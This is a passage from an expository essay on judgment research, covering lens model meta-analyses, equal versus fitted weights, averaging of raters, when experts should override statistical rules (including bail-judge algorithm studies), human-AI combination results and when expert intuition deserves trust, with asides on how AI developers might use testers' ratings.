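*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model studies from five decades. The working paper covers 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments, while the 2008 journal version counts 249 tasks. In the working paper, judges averaged a validity of .55, and models of the judges averaged .64. The averages for the other lens model measures were .81 for linear knowledge (G), .79 for the predictability of the environment (Rₑ), .80 for the judges' consistency (Rₛ) and .05 for unmodeled knowledge (C).

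The model outperformed the judges in every kind of task the researchers studied, but the size of its advantage varied a great deal. The table gives the average C and the average gap between model and judge.

| Kind of task | C | Model's advantage over the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judges were novices | .03 | .11 |
| Judges had some training | .09 | .05 |
| Judges were experts | .17 | .01 |
| Researchers supplied the cues | .03 | .10 |
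| Judges had to work out the cues themselves | .13 | .05 |
| Laboratory study | .04 | .10 |
| Field study | .09 | .06 |

Replacing experts with a model of their own judgments improved accuracy by almost nothing. Experts were not more accurate than novices overall, partly because their tasks were less predictable. But more of their accuracy came from things that a weighted sum of the researchers' cues did not capture. The same was true, to a lesser degree, of judges who had to find the cues themselves.

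Experienced testers of an AI model are in both of these groups, since they decide for themselves what to try and what to pay attention to. A developer should therefore expect less from a linear copy of its testers than Goldberg's result suggests. The evidence is limited. Only 27 of the 259 tasks involved experts, and most of the studies were done in laboratories, often with only two or three cues. Karelaia and Hogarth estimated each model's validity by multiplying G and Rₑ, and they note that the proper test is on new cases. An advantage of .01 might disappear in such a test.

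*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, which covers 31 studies, criticises earlier reviews for not correcting for problems such as measurement error. Uncorrected measurement error can make studies seem to differ more than they do, so there is reason for caution about the smaller differences in the table.

Karelaia and Hogarth also looked at how judges improve with practice. After allowing for how well people did at the start, they found that telling judges how the cues relate to the outcome helped, but found no evidence that telling them the outcome of each case did. By analogy, testers may learn little from hearing that a past release went badly unless someone also works out which signs had pointed to trouble.

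### Equal and rough weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) examines whether a model of a judge succeeds because it applies good weights consistently, by comparing the judge's weights with random ones. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had put each cue on a common scale and set its direction by common sense, so that, for example, a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. They then drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each study, and also tried giving every cue the same weight.

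The table shows the average correlation with the outcome in four of their examples. The last column is for a regression fitted to one group of cases and tested on another.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
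| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights or better, and equal weights did better than both. This undermines the explanation of Goldberg's result in which the model keeps the expert's knowledge and removes the lapses. In these studies, any weighted sum with the right sign on each cue would have done about as well. The experts chose the cues and knew whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, but their sense of how much each cue matters added little or nothing.

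Changing the weights makes so little difference because weighted sums of the same cues tend to agree. If one judge counts cue Y twice as heavily as an unrelated cue X, and another does the reverse, their totals still correlate .80. The correlation is higher when the cues are positively related, as test scores and grades usually are.

Fitted weights also suffer from shrinkage when samples are small. Dawes puts the requirement at 15 or 20 cases for each cue before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal ones. The Oregon faculty ratings covered 111 students and three cues, which should have been enough, yet equal weights still reached .48 and fitted weights only .38. (The admissions committee's .19 comes from just 23 of those students, so it is a rough figure.)

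The Minnesota meta-analysis pointed the other way, with plain sums doing somewhat worse than fitted equations. Part of the difference may be that those sums used raw scores, whereas Dawes put all his cues on a common scale before adding them. Without that step, a graduate admissions score in the hundreds would swamp a grade average between 3 and 4. Sample size matters too. Goldberg's data had 861 patients for 11 scores, and fitted weights reached .46 against .34 for equal weights. Equal weights are a good choice when there are few cases or no outcomes to fit, and fitted weights are better when there are plenty of both. Grove and Meehl say optimal weights should do better, though not necessarily by much.

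Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that models of judges outperform the judges themselves. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their models about 72%. Goldberg then reanalysed the data after rescaling some financial ratios that had a few extreme values, and 72% of the models did better than their officers. It is fair to object that he made this adjustment after seeing the result. The officers and their models both did worse than the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone, which classified 80% of the firms correctly.

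The same argument about weights applies when nobody can measure the outcome, as is usually the case for developers. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch from their standard bullet to a hollow-point one that was better at stopping attackers, and civil liberties groups objected that it caused worse injuries. Both sides hired ballistics experts and argued for one bullet or the other. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked policymakers what they cared about, and they named stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The bullet with the best total had more stopping power and less risk of injury than the standard one, and the city adopted it.

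### Averaging several judges

A developer can reduce noise in its testers' ratings without a regression by asking several people to rate the same AI model and averaging their ratings. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of his 29 psychologists, the result correlated .35 with the diagnosis, compared with .28 for the typical psychologist and .31 for the typical regression model of a psychologist. A regression model of the averaged ratings reached only .33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, raising Rₛ from .77 to .89, so the model had little noise left to remove, and it left out what the group had learned from patterns among the scores.

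The gain from averaging depends on how accurate the judges are and how much they agree. If each of k judges has validity r, their ratings have the same spread, and any two of them correlate a on average, then

validity of the average = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × a))

Dawes gives a formula for the validity of an average of cues, which also applies to judges because a judge's rating can serve as a cue. If n judges each have validity r and correlate a with one another, their average has validity r√(n / (1 + (n − 1)a)). Five testers who each have a validity of .30 and correlate .40 with one another would therefore produce an average rating with a validity of about .42. As the group grows, the validity approaches but never exceeds r / √a, which here is .47.

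| Number of testers | Testers correlate .20 | Testers correlate .40 | Testers correlate .70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | .30 | .30 |
| 2 | .39 | .36 | .33 |
| 5 | .50 | .42 | .34 |
| 10 | .57 | .44 | .35 |
| Upper limit | .67 | .47 | .36 |

Two testers who rarely agree are more informative together than ten who usually agree, as long as each is equally accurate. The formula also covers one tester who rates the same model on several days. If those ratings correlated .61, as the pathologists' did, no number of repeats would raise that tester's accuracy above .38. Three different testers whose ratings correlated .40 would reach that level.

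### Shared blind spots

Judges may agree because they are all tracking the truth or because they are all making the same mistake. If testers with a validity of .30 shared no errors, their ratings would correlate only .09 (.30 × .30), and the average of a very large group of them would be almost perfect. If their ratings correlate .40 instead, most of their agreement comes from shared errors. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors they share.

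Goldberg's psychologists had many errors in common. For an average of 29 judges to reach .35 when each reaches .28, the formula implies that any two of them correlated about .63. With that much agreement, five psychologists would have reached .33, the other 24 added only .02, and no number of them could have exceeded about .35. The 11 scores could predict better than that, since a simple formula that added three of them and subtracted two others reached .44. The psychologists had much the same ideas about which scores mattered, and some of those ideas were wrong. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser had warned in 1965 that a model built from several judges would reproduce their common misconceptions, and an average does the same.

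Testers at an AI company often have similar jobs and have used the same earlier models, and they may all try a new one for an hour or two in the same week. If a fault appears only after a month of daily conversation, or only with users in distress, adding more testers like them won't reveal it, but adding one with different habits might, even if that person is no more accurate than the rest.

Discussion before rating makes the problem worse. If the most senior of five testers opens a meeting by saying that the model seems fine, the others may shade their ratings towards hers. If this raises the correlation between their ratings from .40 to .70, and each tester is no more accurate than before, the validity of the average falls from .42 to .34. The managers are likely to trust this less accurate average more, because five testers who agree look more convincing than five who differ. Discussion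 can also help, when one tester has found something and tells the others how to reproduce it. If everyone writes down a rating before talking, the group gets independent ratings and can still share what each tester found.

Some methods reduce noise between judges without using the right answers. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 643 people estimated the prices of New York apartments and then reviewed their estimates, either one at a time or in pairs that they had ranked in the opposite order from most people. Those who reviewed pairs changed their estimates more often, and their final estimates were more accurate and closer to one another. A computer chose the pairs using only other people's comparisons, not actual prices. But the method worked because most people were roughly right about which apartment cost more. It moves people towards the majority, so if most people make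 the same mistake, it will make their estimates more consistent but not more accurate.

A developer that wants to rely on its best tester will have trouble identifying that person without outcomes to check against. Among Goldberg's psychologists, consistency in rating patients was unrelated to accuracy. Models of psychologists who resembled the group average did about as well as the average. Models of those who differed from it did either much better or much worse, and nothing in the ratings showed which.

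An average also hides the occasional tester who is right when the others are wrong. If four testers rate a model 2 out of 5 for flattery, and a fifth, the only one who talked with it at length about a personal decision, rates it 5, the average is 2.6.

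## When an expert should override the rule

A formula can miss the one fact that settles a case, because it uses only the facts its designers put into it. In his 1954 book, Meehl describes a sociologist whose equation predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night. From facts such as age and occupation, it gives Professor X a .84 probability of going on Friday. If the sociologist then learns that Professor X broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, he should obviously drop the prediction. Psychologists use the term "broken-leg case" for any situation in which a fact outside the formula justifies overriding it.

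Clinicians who dislike formulas are fond of the broken-leg example, since almost every patient is unusual in some way. But the example supports their case only to the extent that those unusual facts resemble a broken leg.

### What makes the override right

Hip casts are so rare that the sociologist had no data from which to work out a weight for them. He also could not have covered every such possibility in advance. Grove and Meehl point out that ten yes-or-no facts already divide people into 1,024 groups, and that the number doubles with each further fact.

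Two observers will also agree that the cast is there, and psychologists of every school will agree that it keeps its wearer from going to the cinema. Grove and Meehl call these "two near certainties" and argue that the usual override by a parole board or an admissions committee has neither.

Finally, the equation does not already include the fact. If it accounted for injuries, the .84 would reflect the broken leg, and lowering it again would count the injury twice. People who see only a final score can easily make this mistake.

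A vague sense that a case is different usually lacks most of these features. Suppose a parole board member feels that a prisoner has reformed. Another member may not see it, and nobody has counted how often prisoners who give that impression stay out of trouble. The feeling may come from the prisoner's age and clean prison record, which the rule already includes. It could also be skilled intuition, a fast recognition of cues that do predict the outcome, but the board member cannot tell which it is from the strength of the feeling.

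The higher the probability an equation gives, the stronger a new fact must be to reverse its prediction. A probability of .84 means that among people with Professor X's score, 5.25 go to the cinema for every one who stays at home. To make staying at home the better prediction, a fact must be more than 5.25 times as common among those who stay at home as among those who go. A hip cast easily meets this requirement. Suppose instead that Professor X sounded tired on the telephone, and that tiredness is twice as common among those who stay at home. His chance of going drops to about 72%, so the sociologist should still predict that he will go. Many impressions probably carry some information that a formula could use, but are too weak to reverse a prediction.

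Grove and Meehl concede that although each kind of broken-leg exception may be rare, there are many kinds, and together they could affect a sizable group of people for whom the formula is wrong. Whether experts can identify that group is an empirical question, and we can calculate how good they would have to be at it to improve on the formula.

### The arithmetic of overrides

When a prediction is yes or no, overriding the rule reverses its answer, which corrects a mistake if the rule was wrong and creates one if it was right. Overrides therefore improve accuracy only if the rule was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

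Suppose a rule is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and an expert overrides it in 100. In 35 of those the rule was wrong, so the expert gains 35 correct predictions. In the other 65 the rule was right, so the expert loses 65. The total falls to 770. In general, if an expert overrides n cases and the rule was wrong in a share p of them, the number of correct predictions changes by

n × (2p − 1)

With n = 100 and p = .35, the change is −30.

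This expert does have some insight. The rule is wrong in 20% of all cases, so overriding 100 at random would have corrected only about 20 mistakes and lowered the total to 740. The expert found 35 mistakes but still lowered the total. To break even with this rule, an expert must choose cases in which mistakes are two and a half times as common as usual. That figure rises to five times if the rule is right 90% of the time and ten times if it is right 95% of the time, so justified overrides should be rarer when the rule is more accurate.

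The threshold of one half is right only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If wrongly releasing a prisoner is four times as bad as wrongly holding one, overriding a recommendation to release is justified when the rule is wrong in more than one in five such cases, and overriding a recommendation to detain only when it is wrong in more than four in five. But someone who thinks one mistake is that much worse should first check whether the rule's cut-off already reflects this. If it doesn't, moving the cut-off is better than overriding, because it fixes the problem for every prisoner and not only for those the expert notices.

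Clinicians and the formula are equally accurate where they agree, so if clinicians were usually right where they disagreed, they would be more accurate overall. The comparative studies show that they are not. Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' departures from the formula must, on balance, be mistakes. Clinicians may not notice this because they remember the cases where they could have corrected the formula and forget those where they would have introduced an error.

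The argument has a gap, which Grove and Meehl point out themselves. A clinician who has noticed nothing special can still disagree with a formula by weighting the same facts badly or inconsistently, and those disagreements may hide a few good ones. In the example, suppose that 10 of the 100 overrides rested on a real broken leg, and that the rule was wrong in 9 of those 10 and in 26 of the other 90. The expert's overall record still looks bad, at 35 out of 100. But if the expert had made only the 10 broken-leg overrides, the number of correct predictions would have risen to 808.

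Grove and Meehl therefore advised clinicians to learn that formulas generally do better and to override them only in clear-cut cases. In 1996, they knew of no study that had tested whether such overrides improve results.

### Bail judges and an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how overrides affected the accuracy of bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A bail judge decides whether an arrested person goes home or stays in jail until the case ends. By law, judges there may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again.

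The judges receive a report with an algorithm's recommendation. The algorithm is a simple points system, closer to Burgess's count for the Illinois parole board than to modern AI. It adds points for factors such as previous convictions and age at first arrest, and converts the totals into scores from 1 to 6. It recommends detention when a defendant gets the highest score for the risk of new crime, which happened in about 16% of cases. The report also contains information the algorithm does not use, including a description of the charges, the defendant's address and notes from a pretrial officer.

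Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges handled 37,855 cases and overrode the algorithm in 18% of them. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. These overrides were too frequent for all of them to have rested on something as rare as a broken leg.

Comparing judges directly by their defendants' misconduct rates would be unfair, because a strict judge who releases only the safest defendants will tend to see less misconduct than an equally skilled lenient one. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants in the same order as the algorithm would match its misconduct rate, however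 strict the judge was. Any difference reflects how well the judge tells risky defendants from safe ones, compared with the algorithm.

However, the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge kept in jail, and nobody could observe how they would have behaved. The researchers could estimate this because defendants arrested at the same time and place got a judge more or less at random. Different judges therefore saw similar people, and some released nearly everyone below a given score. For each score, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against that judge's release rate. They then extended a line through the points to a release rate of 100%, which gave the estimated misconduct rate if everyone had been released. The estimates were 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing.

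Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates, a 15% increase over the average rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than chance, so they could have released the same share of defendants by lottery with no more misconduct.

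The 90% figure is fairly reliable, but the 70% figure is much less so. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be well under half. It also compares all of a judge's releases with a lottery, rather than only her overrides. The 2.4-point figure is a more useful summary, and its standard error is only 0.5 points.

All of these numbers depend on extending the line. Without any assumption about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues checked how much their result depended on the extension by extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each score and allowing for the best and worst cases beyond that. They still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

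Judges might also have had goals other than low misconduct. A judge who cared mostly about violent crime could look unskilled on a measure that includes missed court dates. But the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crime, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. They were also similar for defendants of different races, ages and levels of education. Judges could still have had aims that these checks missed, such as keeping a parent at home, but the law did not allow judges to pursue them.

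Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies*, with the same headline result.

### How the better judges used what they knew

Judges who did well in their earlier cases generally did well in later ones, so luck alone does not explain the differences between them. For every percentage point by which a judge was predicted to trail the algorithm, based on the first half of her cases, she trailed it by about 0.7 points in the second half.

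The better judges were hard to recognise in advance. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience, and neither a law degree nor a past as a prosecutor made a significant difference. The only significant difference was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. Using seniority to decide who may override would therefore have gained a court little.

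Better and worse judges also used the algorithm's own inputs in much the same way. For example, both groups were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole than someone with the same risk score who was not. The risk score already included that fact, so both groups seem to have counted it twice.

To see where the groups differed, Angelova and colleagues modelled each group's decisions, much as Goldberg had modelled his psychologists. They used only the algorithm's inputs to predict whom the judges would release. The better judges outperformed their model, which suggests that they knew something useful that the inputs left out. The worse judges, who did worse than their model, raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the algorithm. Their consistent use of the inputs explained only 0.7 points of that increase, and much of the rest probably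 came from noise and from giving weight to the wrong details.

Some of those details were in the reports. The worse judges were less likely than the better ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. The worse judges were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, although these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, and less on race.

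The better and worse judges also reacted differently to bad news. After a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial at home, release rates over that judge's next four shifts fell by 5.4 percentage points, and misconduct among those released barely changed. Such a case is almost no evidence about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had made the original decision to release. The worse judges accounted for the drop. Their release rates fell by 5.6 points, while the better judges' rose by a statistically insignificant 0.2. A judge may well have felt that the next defendant was dangerous because of someone else's case.

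Individual estimates were too imprecise to identify the best 10% of judges by name, so the "better" group in these comparisons included every judge whose estimated chance of trailing the algorithm was below 90%. Some of them probably did trail it. The better judges were also more likely to attach conditions to release, such as supervision or drug treatment, while the worse ones relied more on cash bail. If supervision prevents misconduct, some of the better judges' advantage came from choosing conditions that changed what defendants did. That skill is valuable, but it is different from knowing when a prediction is wrong.

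Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm the information that skilled judges use. Unlike hip casts, mental illness and drug problems are common among people who are arrested, so a statistician has enough cases to fit weights for them. Judges then no longer need to handle them as exceptions.

### Hiring, medicine and college advising

Most research on overrides studies experts other than judges. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Workers hired using the test stayed in their jobs about 15% longer. Managers could overrule the test, and those who did so more often made worse hires, even when choosing from similar applicants.

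A high override rate was thus a warning sign among hiring managers, but among bail judges the rate had no significant relation to performance. The difference may lie in the information each group had. A bail judge's report contained several relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. The managers may have had little beyond an interview, which Grove and colleagues had already found was associated with poorer human predictions. In either setting, an organisation would have to check how the overrides turned out, because their number alone does not show whether they are good.

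The evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others, which found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by differences in how much patients stood to benefit. But Finkelstein and others found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Doctors presumably want the best treatment for their own families, so these departures may reflect knowledge of when a guideline does not fit. They could also reflect overconfidence, and the finding is consistent with either explanation.

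Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, give a more favourable picture of experts. They studied a programme at Georgia State University in which software flagged students at risk of dropping out, and advisors met them and decided what to do. Over four years, five advisors recorded 5,269 meetings and which of 20 kinds of help they had given, such as correcting a timetable or sending the student to a careers counsellor.

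For each kind of help, the researchers tested whether students who received it had different grades or dropout rates from those who didn't, after controlling for all the data an algorithm could have used. If they did, the advisor was probably responding to information the algorithm lacked. Five kinds of help showed such a difference, and they made up about two thirds of all the help given. The advisors' notes mention money troubles, career plans and family circumstances, which don't appear in a university's records.

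This is good evidence that advisors knew things the software didn't, but weaker evidence that they acted on them well. Schechtman and colleagues say that the test is necessary but not sufficient, and that such records can't prove the help was well aimed. With up to 20 kinds of help to test, one of the five could also have passed by chance. A randomised trial at eleven institutions found that the programme as a whole raised Georgia State's graduation rate by seven percentage points, but it found no significant benefit at the other ten. In any case, the advisors weren't contradicting a prediction. Even when software correctly flags a student as likely to drop out, someone still has to find out why, and Meehl's arithmetic doesn't apply to that work.

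The most recent review on criminal justice, by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*, covers research on risk tools for judges, mostly from the United States. It reports that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. A tool can predict more accurately than judges and still fail to improve decisions, because judges may ignore it. Judges often override the tools, but there is limited evidence on when doing so helps, and so little basis for general advice. The review was not systematic and may have missed some studies, but it suggests that Angelova and colleagues' research is still unusual.

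### Distrust and over-reliance

People override rules too often partly because they lose faith in a rule after seeing it make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, based on their admissions files. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts and the results were less likely to choose the model than those who had not, even though many of them had just seen it do better than the person.

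The participants had seen the model make errors, and they seem to have judged it more harshly for them than they judged a person for theirs. In a task with a lot of chance in it, every method will often be wrong. If a model is wrong in one case out of five, a user who gives up on it after a striking failure may go back to a method that is wrong in one out of three. A failure with no known cause is one of the model's expected errors, so a failure is a reason to override the rule next time only if the user can say what caused it and sees the same cause again.

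People also make the opposite mistake of following a rule when they should not. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for their decisions. Presumably a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice will get less of the blame if that person goes on to commit a crime.

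This is compatible with the modest overall effects that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, since borderline cases are only some of a judge's work. But it means that a judge can follow a rule for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. If judges also find it safer to follow the rule when they have noticed a real broken leg, they will not make the few overrides that are worth making.

Schechtman and colleagues cite research by Balakrishnan and others in which people combined their own judgments with an algorithm's. The same people relied too much on the algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable. Always averaging the two judgments would produce this pattern. Someone who did this would give Professor X, in his hip cast, a 42% chance of going to the cinema. On an ordinary Friday, he would average the formula's good prediction with his own poor guess.

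### People and AI together

Hemmer and colleagues (2021) found 53 articles that compared a person alone, an algorithm alone, and a person who saw the algorithm's advice. The person with the advice did best in only 16 of them, though many organisations assume that this combination will do better than either alone.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI system did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the person or the system working alone, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The losses were in tasks that involved a decision, such as classifying images or forecasting demand. There were signs of a gain in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text.

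"Whichever was better" is a demanding standard, because an organisation often does not know beforehand which will be better. A hospital that cannot tell whether its doctors or its software are more accurate might reasonably combine their judgments, accepting a small average loss to avoid choosing the wrong one. The combination is harder to defend if the hospital has kept a record of both and knows which is more accurate.

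The average also combines two kinds of experiment with different results. Pairing a person with an AI system usually improved on both when the person alone was more accurate, but usually did worse than the system alone when the system was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves on it. The bail judges fit this pattern, since a small group improved on the algorithm and a large group would have done better to follow it. The experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. As systems become more accurate, people's changes will make results worse on more tasks, unless those people have information that the system lacks.

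## When expert intuition can be trusted

Most of the experts in these studies lost to simple rules or tied with them, but some professionals do notice things that no rule contains. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which intuitive judgments went wrong, while the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire officers and other professionals and came away impressed. The two expected to disagree, but after several years of work they published a joint paper in 2009 with the subtitle "A Failure to Disagree". They conclude that an intuition deserves trust if the setting is predictable enough and the expert has had a good chance to learn its patterns, and that the expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

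### Intuition as recognition

Both accept a definition that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of research on human problem-solving, gave in 1992: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation brings stored information to mind, and that information supplies the answer. A nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill, perhaps without being able to say how she knows, is doing much the same thing as anyone who notices on the phone that a friend sounds tired.

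Chess is the clearest example of expert intuition that can be trusted. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters usually spot the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often never consider them. Simon and William Chase later estimated that a master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces and needs about 10,000 hours to reach that level. Chess is also one of the few fields where anyone can check an expert's skill, because players' ratings come from their wins and losses.

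If intuition is recognition, the setting must contain cues to recognise. Kahneman and Klein call a setting a high-validity environment when it has stable links between identifiable cues and what happens next. The cues need not make the outcome certain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the odds are stable, so he can learn which bets are favourable. The expert must also have learned the cues, which takes long practice with quick, clear feedback. Even then, some people learn much faster than others, and most dedicated chess players never become grandmasters.

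The claim about feedback seems to conflict with Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that telling judges the outcome of each case did not help them improve. The difference may lie in what the learner sees. Many of their judges saw two or three numbers and then an outcome, whereas a nurse watches a baby get worse over several hours and can connect the illness with the signs that came before it. This explanation is plausible, but it would need to be tested.

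### Fire officers and neonatal nurses

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents they had attended. At 127 of the 156 points where an officer could have acted in more than one way, he recognised the situation as a familiar kind and knew what to do without considering an alternative. Most decisions took less than a minute. Before acting, an officer may run through the plan in his head to see whether it would work, and he looks for another only if he cannot fix the first one.

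In one incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and very quiet. He did not understand what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The source of the fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues suggest he noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do.

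One fire, at an oil pumping station, took almost a week to control, and the local officers had never dealt with anything like it. They relied on recognition for 10 of their 22 decisions, compared with 117 of 134 at the other incidents, and eventually called in consultants. This is what Kahneman and Klein's account predicts for people who have had no practice with a situation.

The study shows how officers decide, but it is weak evidence that they decide well. Klein and colleagues did not set out to test whether the decisions were correct, and they found errors of judgment in some incidents. They relied on officers' memories of unusual fires. The case for trusting the officers rests mostly on the argument that burning buildings give warning signs and that officers soon learn whether they read them correctly. That argument is reasonable, but the researchers did not count how often officers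 evacuated a building that would not have collapsed.

In Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's 1993 study, neonatal intensive care nurses could detect life-threatening infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. The researchers questioned them in detail about particular cases and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and a colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme.

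The nurses were probably not just repeating textbooks, because the cues were new and other nurses recognised them. But this doesn't show how often the nurses were wrong. Suppose that 5 babies in 100 develop an infection, and that a nurse suspects it in 20 babies, including 4 of the 5. Sixteen of her 20 suspicions are false, yet interviews about only the four correct ones would make her look remarkably accurate. Her suspicions would still be useful, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary examination, while a missed infection may be fatal. The hospital should treat them as a reason to examine the baby, not as a diagnosis.

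In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (1995), Militello used the same kind of interview to study necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20% to 40% of the babies who develop it. She asked nurses for a case in which they had rightly suspected the disease, one in which they had wrongly suspected it, and one in which they had missed it. This makes her study fairer than one that collects only successes, although she doesn't report how often nurses were right or raised false alarms. She was surprised to find few differences between 14 nurses whose managers had nominated them as experts and five nurses with one to three years in intensive care. Militello suggests that two years may be enough to learn the signs, but it may also be that the managers' nominations had little to do with skill in spotting this disease.

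Her results also show that skilled intuition can be turned into something close to a rule. Almost any early sign, such as a swelling abdomen, can have a harmless explanation. Militello found that when two or more early bowel signs appear together with signs of infection, a nurse will usually alert a doctor or the charge nurse, and that any late sign, such as a hard abdomen, calls for immediate attention. A new nurse could follow these instructions to combine the evidence, though she would still have to use her own judgment to collect it, for instance in deciding whether the baby's colour had changed.

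### Stock pickers and political forecasters

Stock picking is close to the opposite case. If public information reliably showed that a company's shares would rise, investors would already have bought them and pushed up the price. Kahneman and Klein therefore say that predictions about individual stocks are made in a setting with practically no validity. Stock pickers get plenty of practice and clear results, but there are almost no reliable patterns for them to learn. Some will do well by luck for several years, and they and their clients may mistake this for skill.

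Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting in the same category. They rely on Philip Tetlock's 2005 research, which found that highly educated and experienced experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They call the task "simply impossible" and illustrate this by asking how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, which nobody could have foreseen.

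Later evidence suggests that they went too far. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. To give the forecasters a fair chance, the researchers had chosen things that change slowly. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise therefore seems to help with only some questions in "long-range politics".

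Forecasting tournaments run for the US intelligence community support a similar conclusion about nearer events. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes how thousands of people answered questions with definite deadlines. Each year the organisers put the most accurate 2% into teams. Their accuracy improved the next year, when it should have fallen back towards the average if they had merely been lucky. They did about 30% better than US intelligence analysts on the same questions, though none of them was a specialist in the subjects. In the terms of the 2009 paper, they practised forecasting on questions that soon had clear answers, while the analysts may have had more knowledge and less of that practice.

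### Confidence and the illusion of validity

In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, Kahneman (2011) recalls helping to assess candidates for officer training as a young man in the Israeli army. He watched groups of soldiers tackle a problem with no appointed leader, interviewed candidates, and felt that he knew each one and could tell how they would do in training and in combat. Reports from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no validity. The assessors accepted this as a general fact but remained just as sure about each new candidate. Kahneman named this the illusion of validity, because it reminded him of visual illusions that persist after the viewer knows they are false.

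People stay confident despite such evidence because their confidence depends largely on whether the available facts fit together into a coherent story. Facts that repeat one another can therefore make people more confident without making them more accurate. For example, a soldier who takes charge, speaks clearly and looks strong seems likely to become a good officer, even if the three traits convey much the same information and none predicts much.

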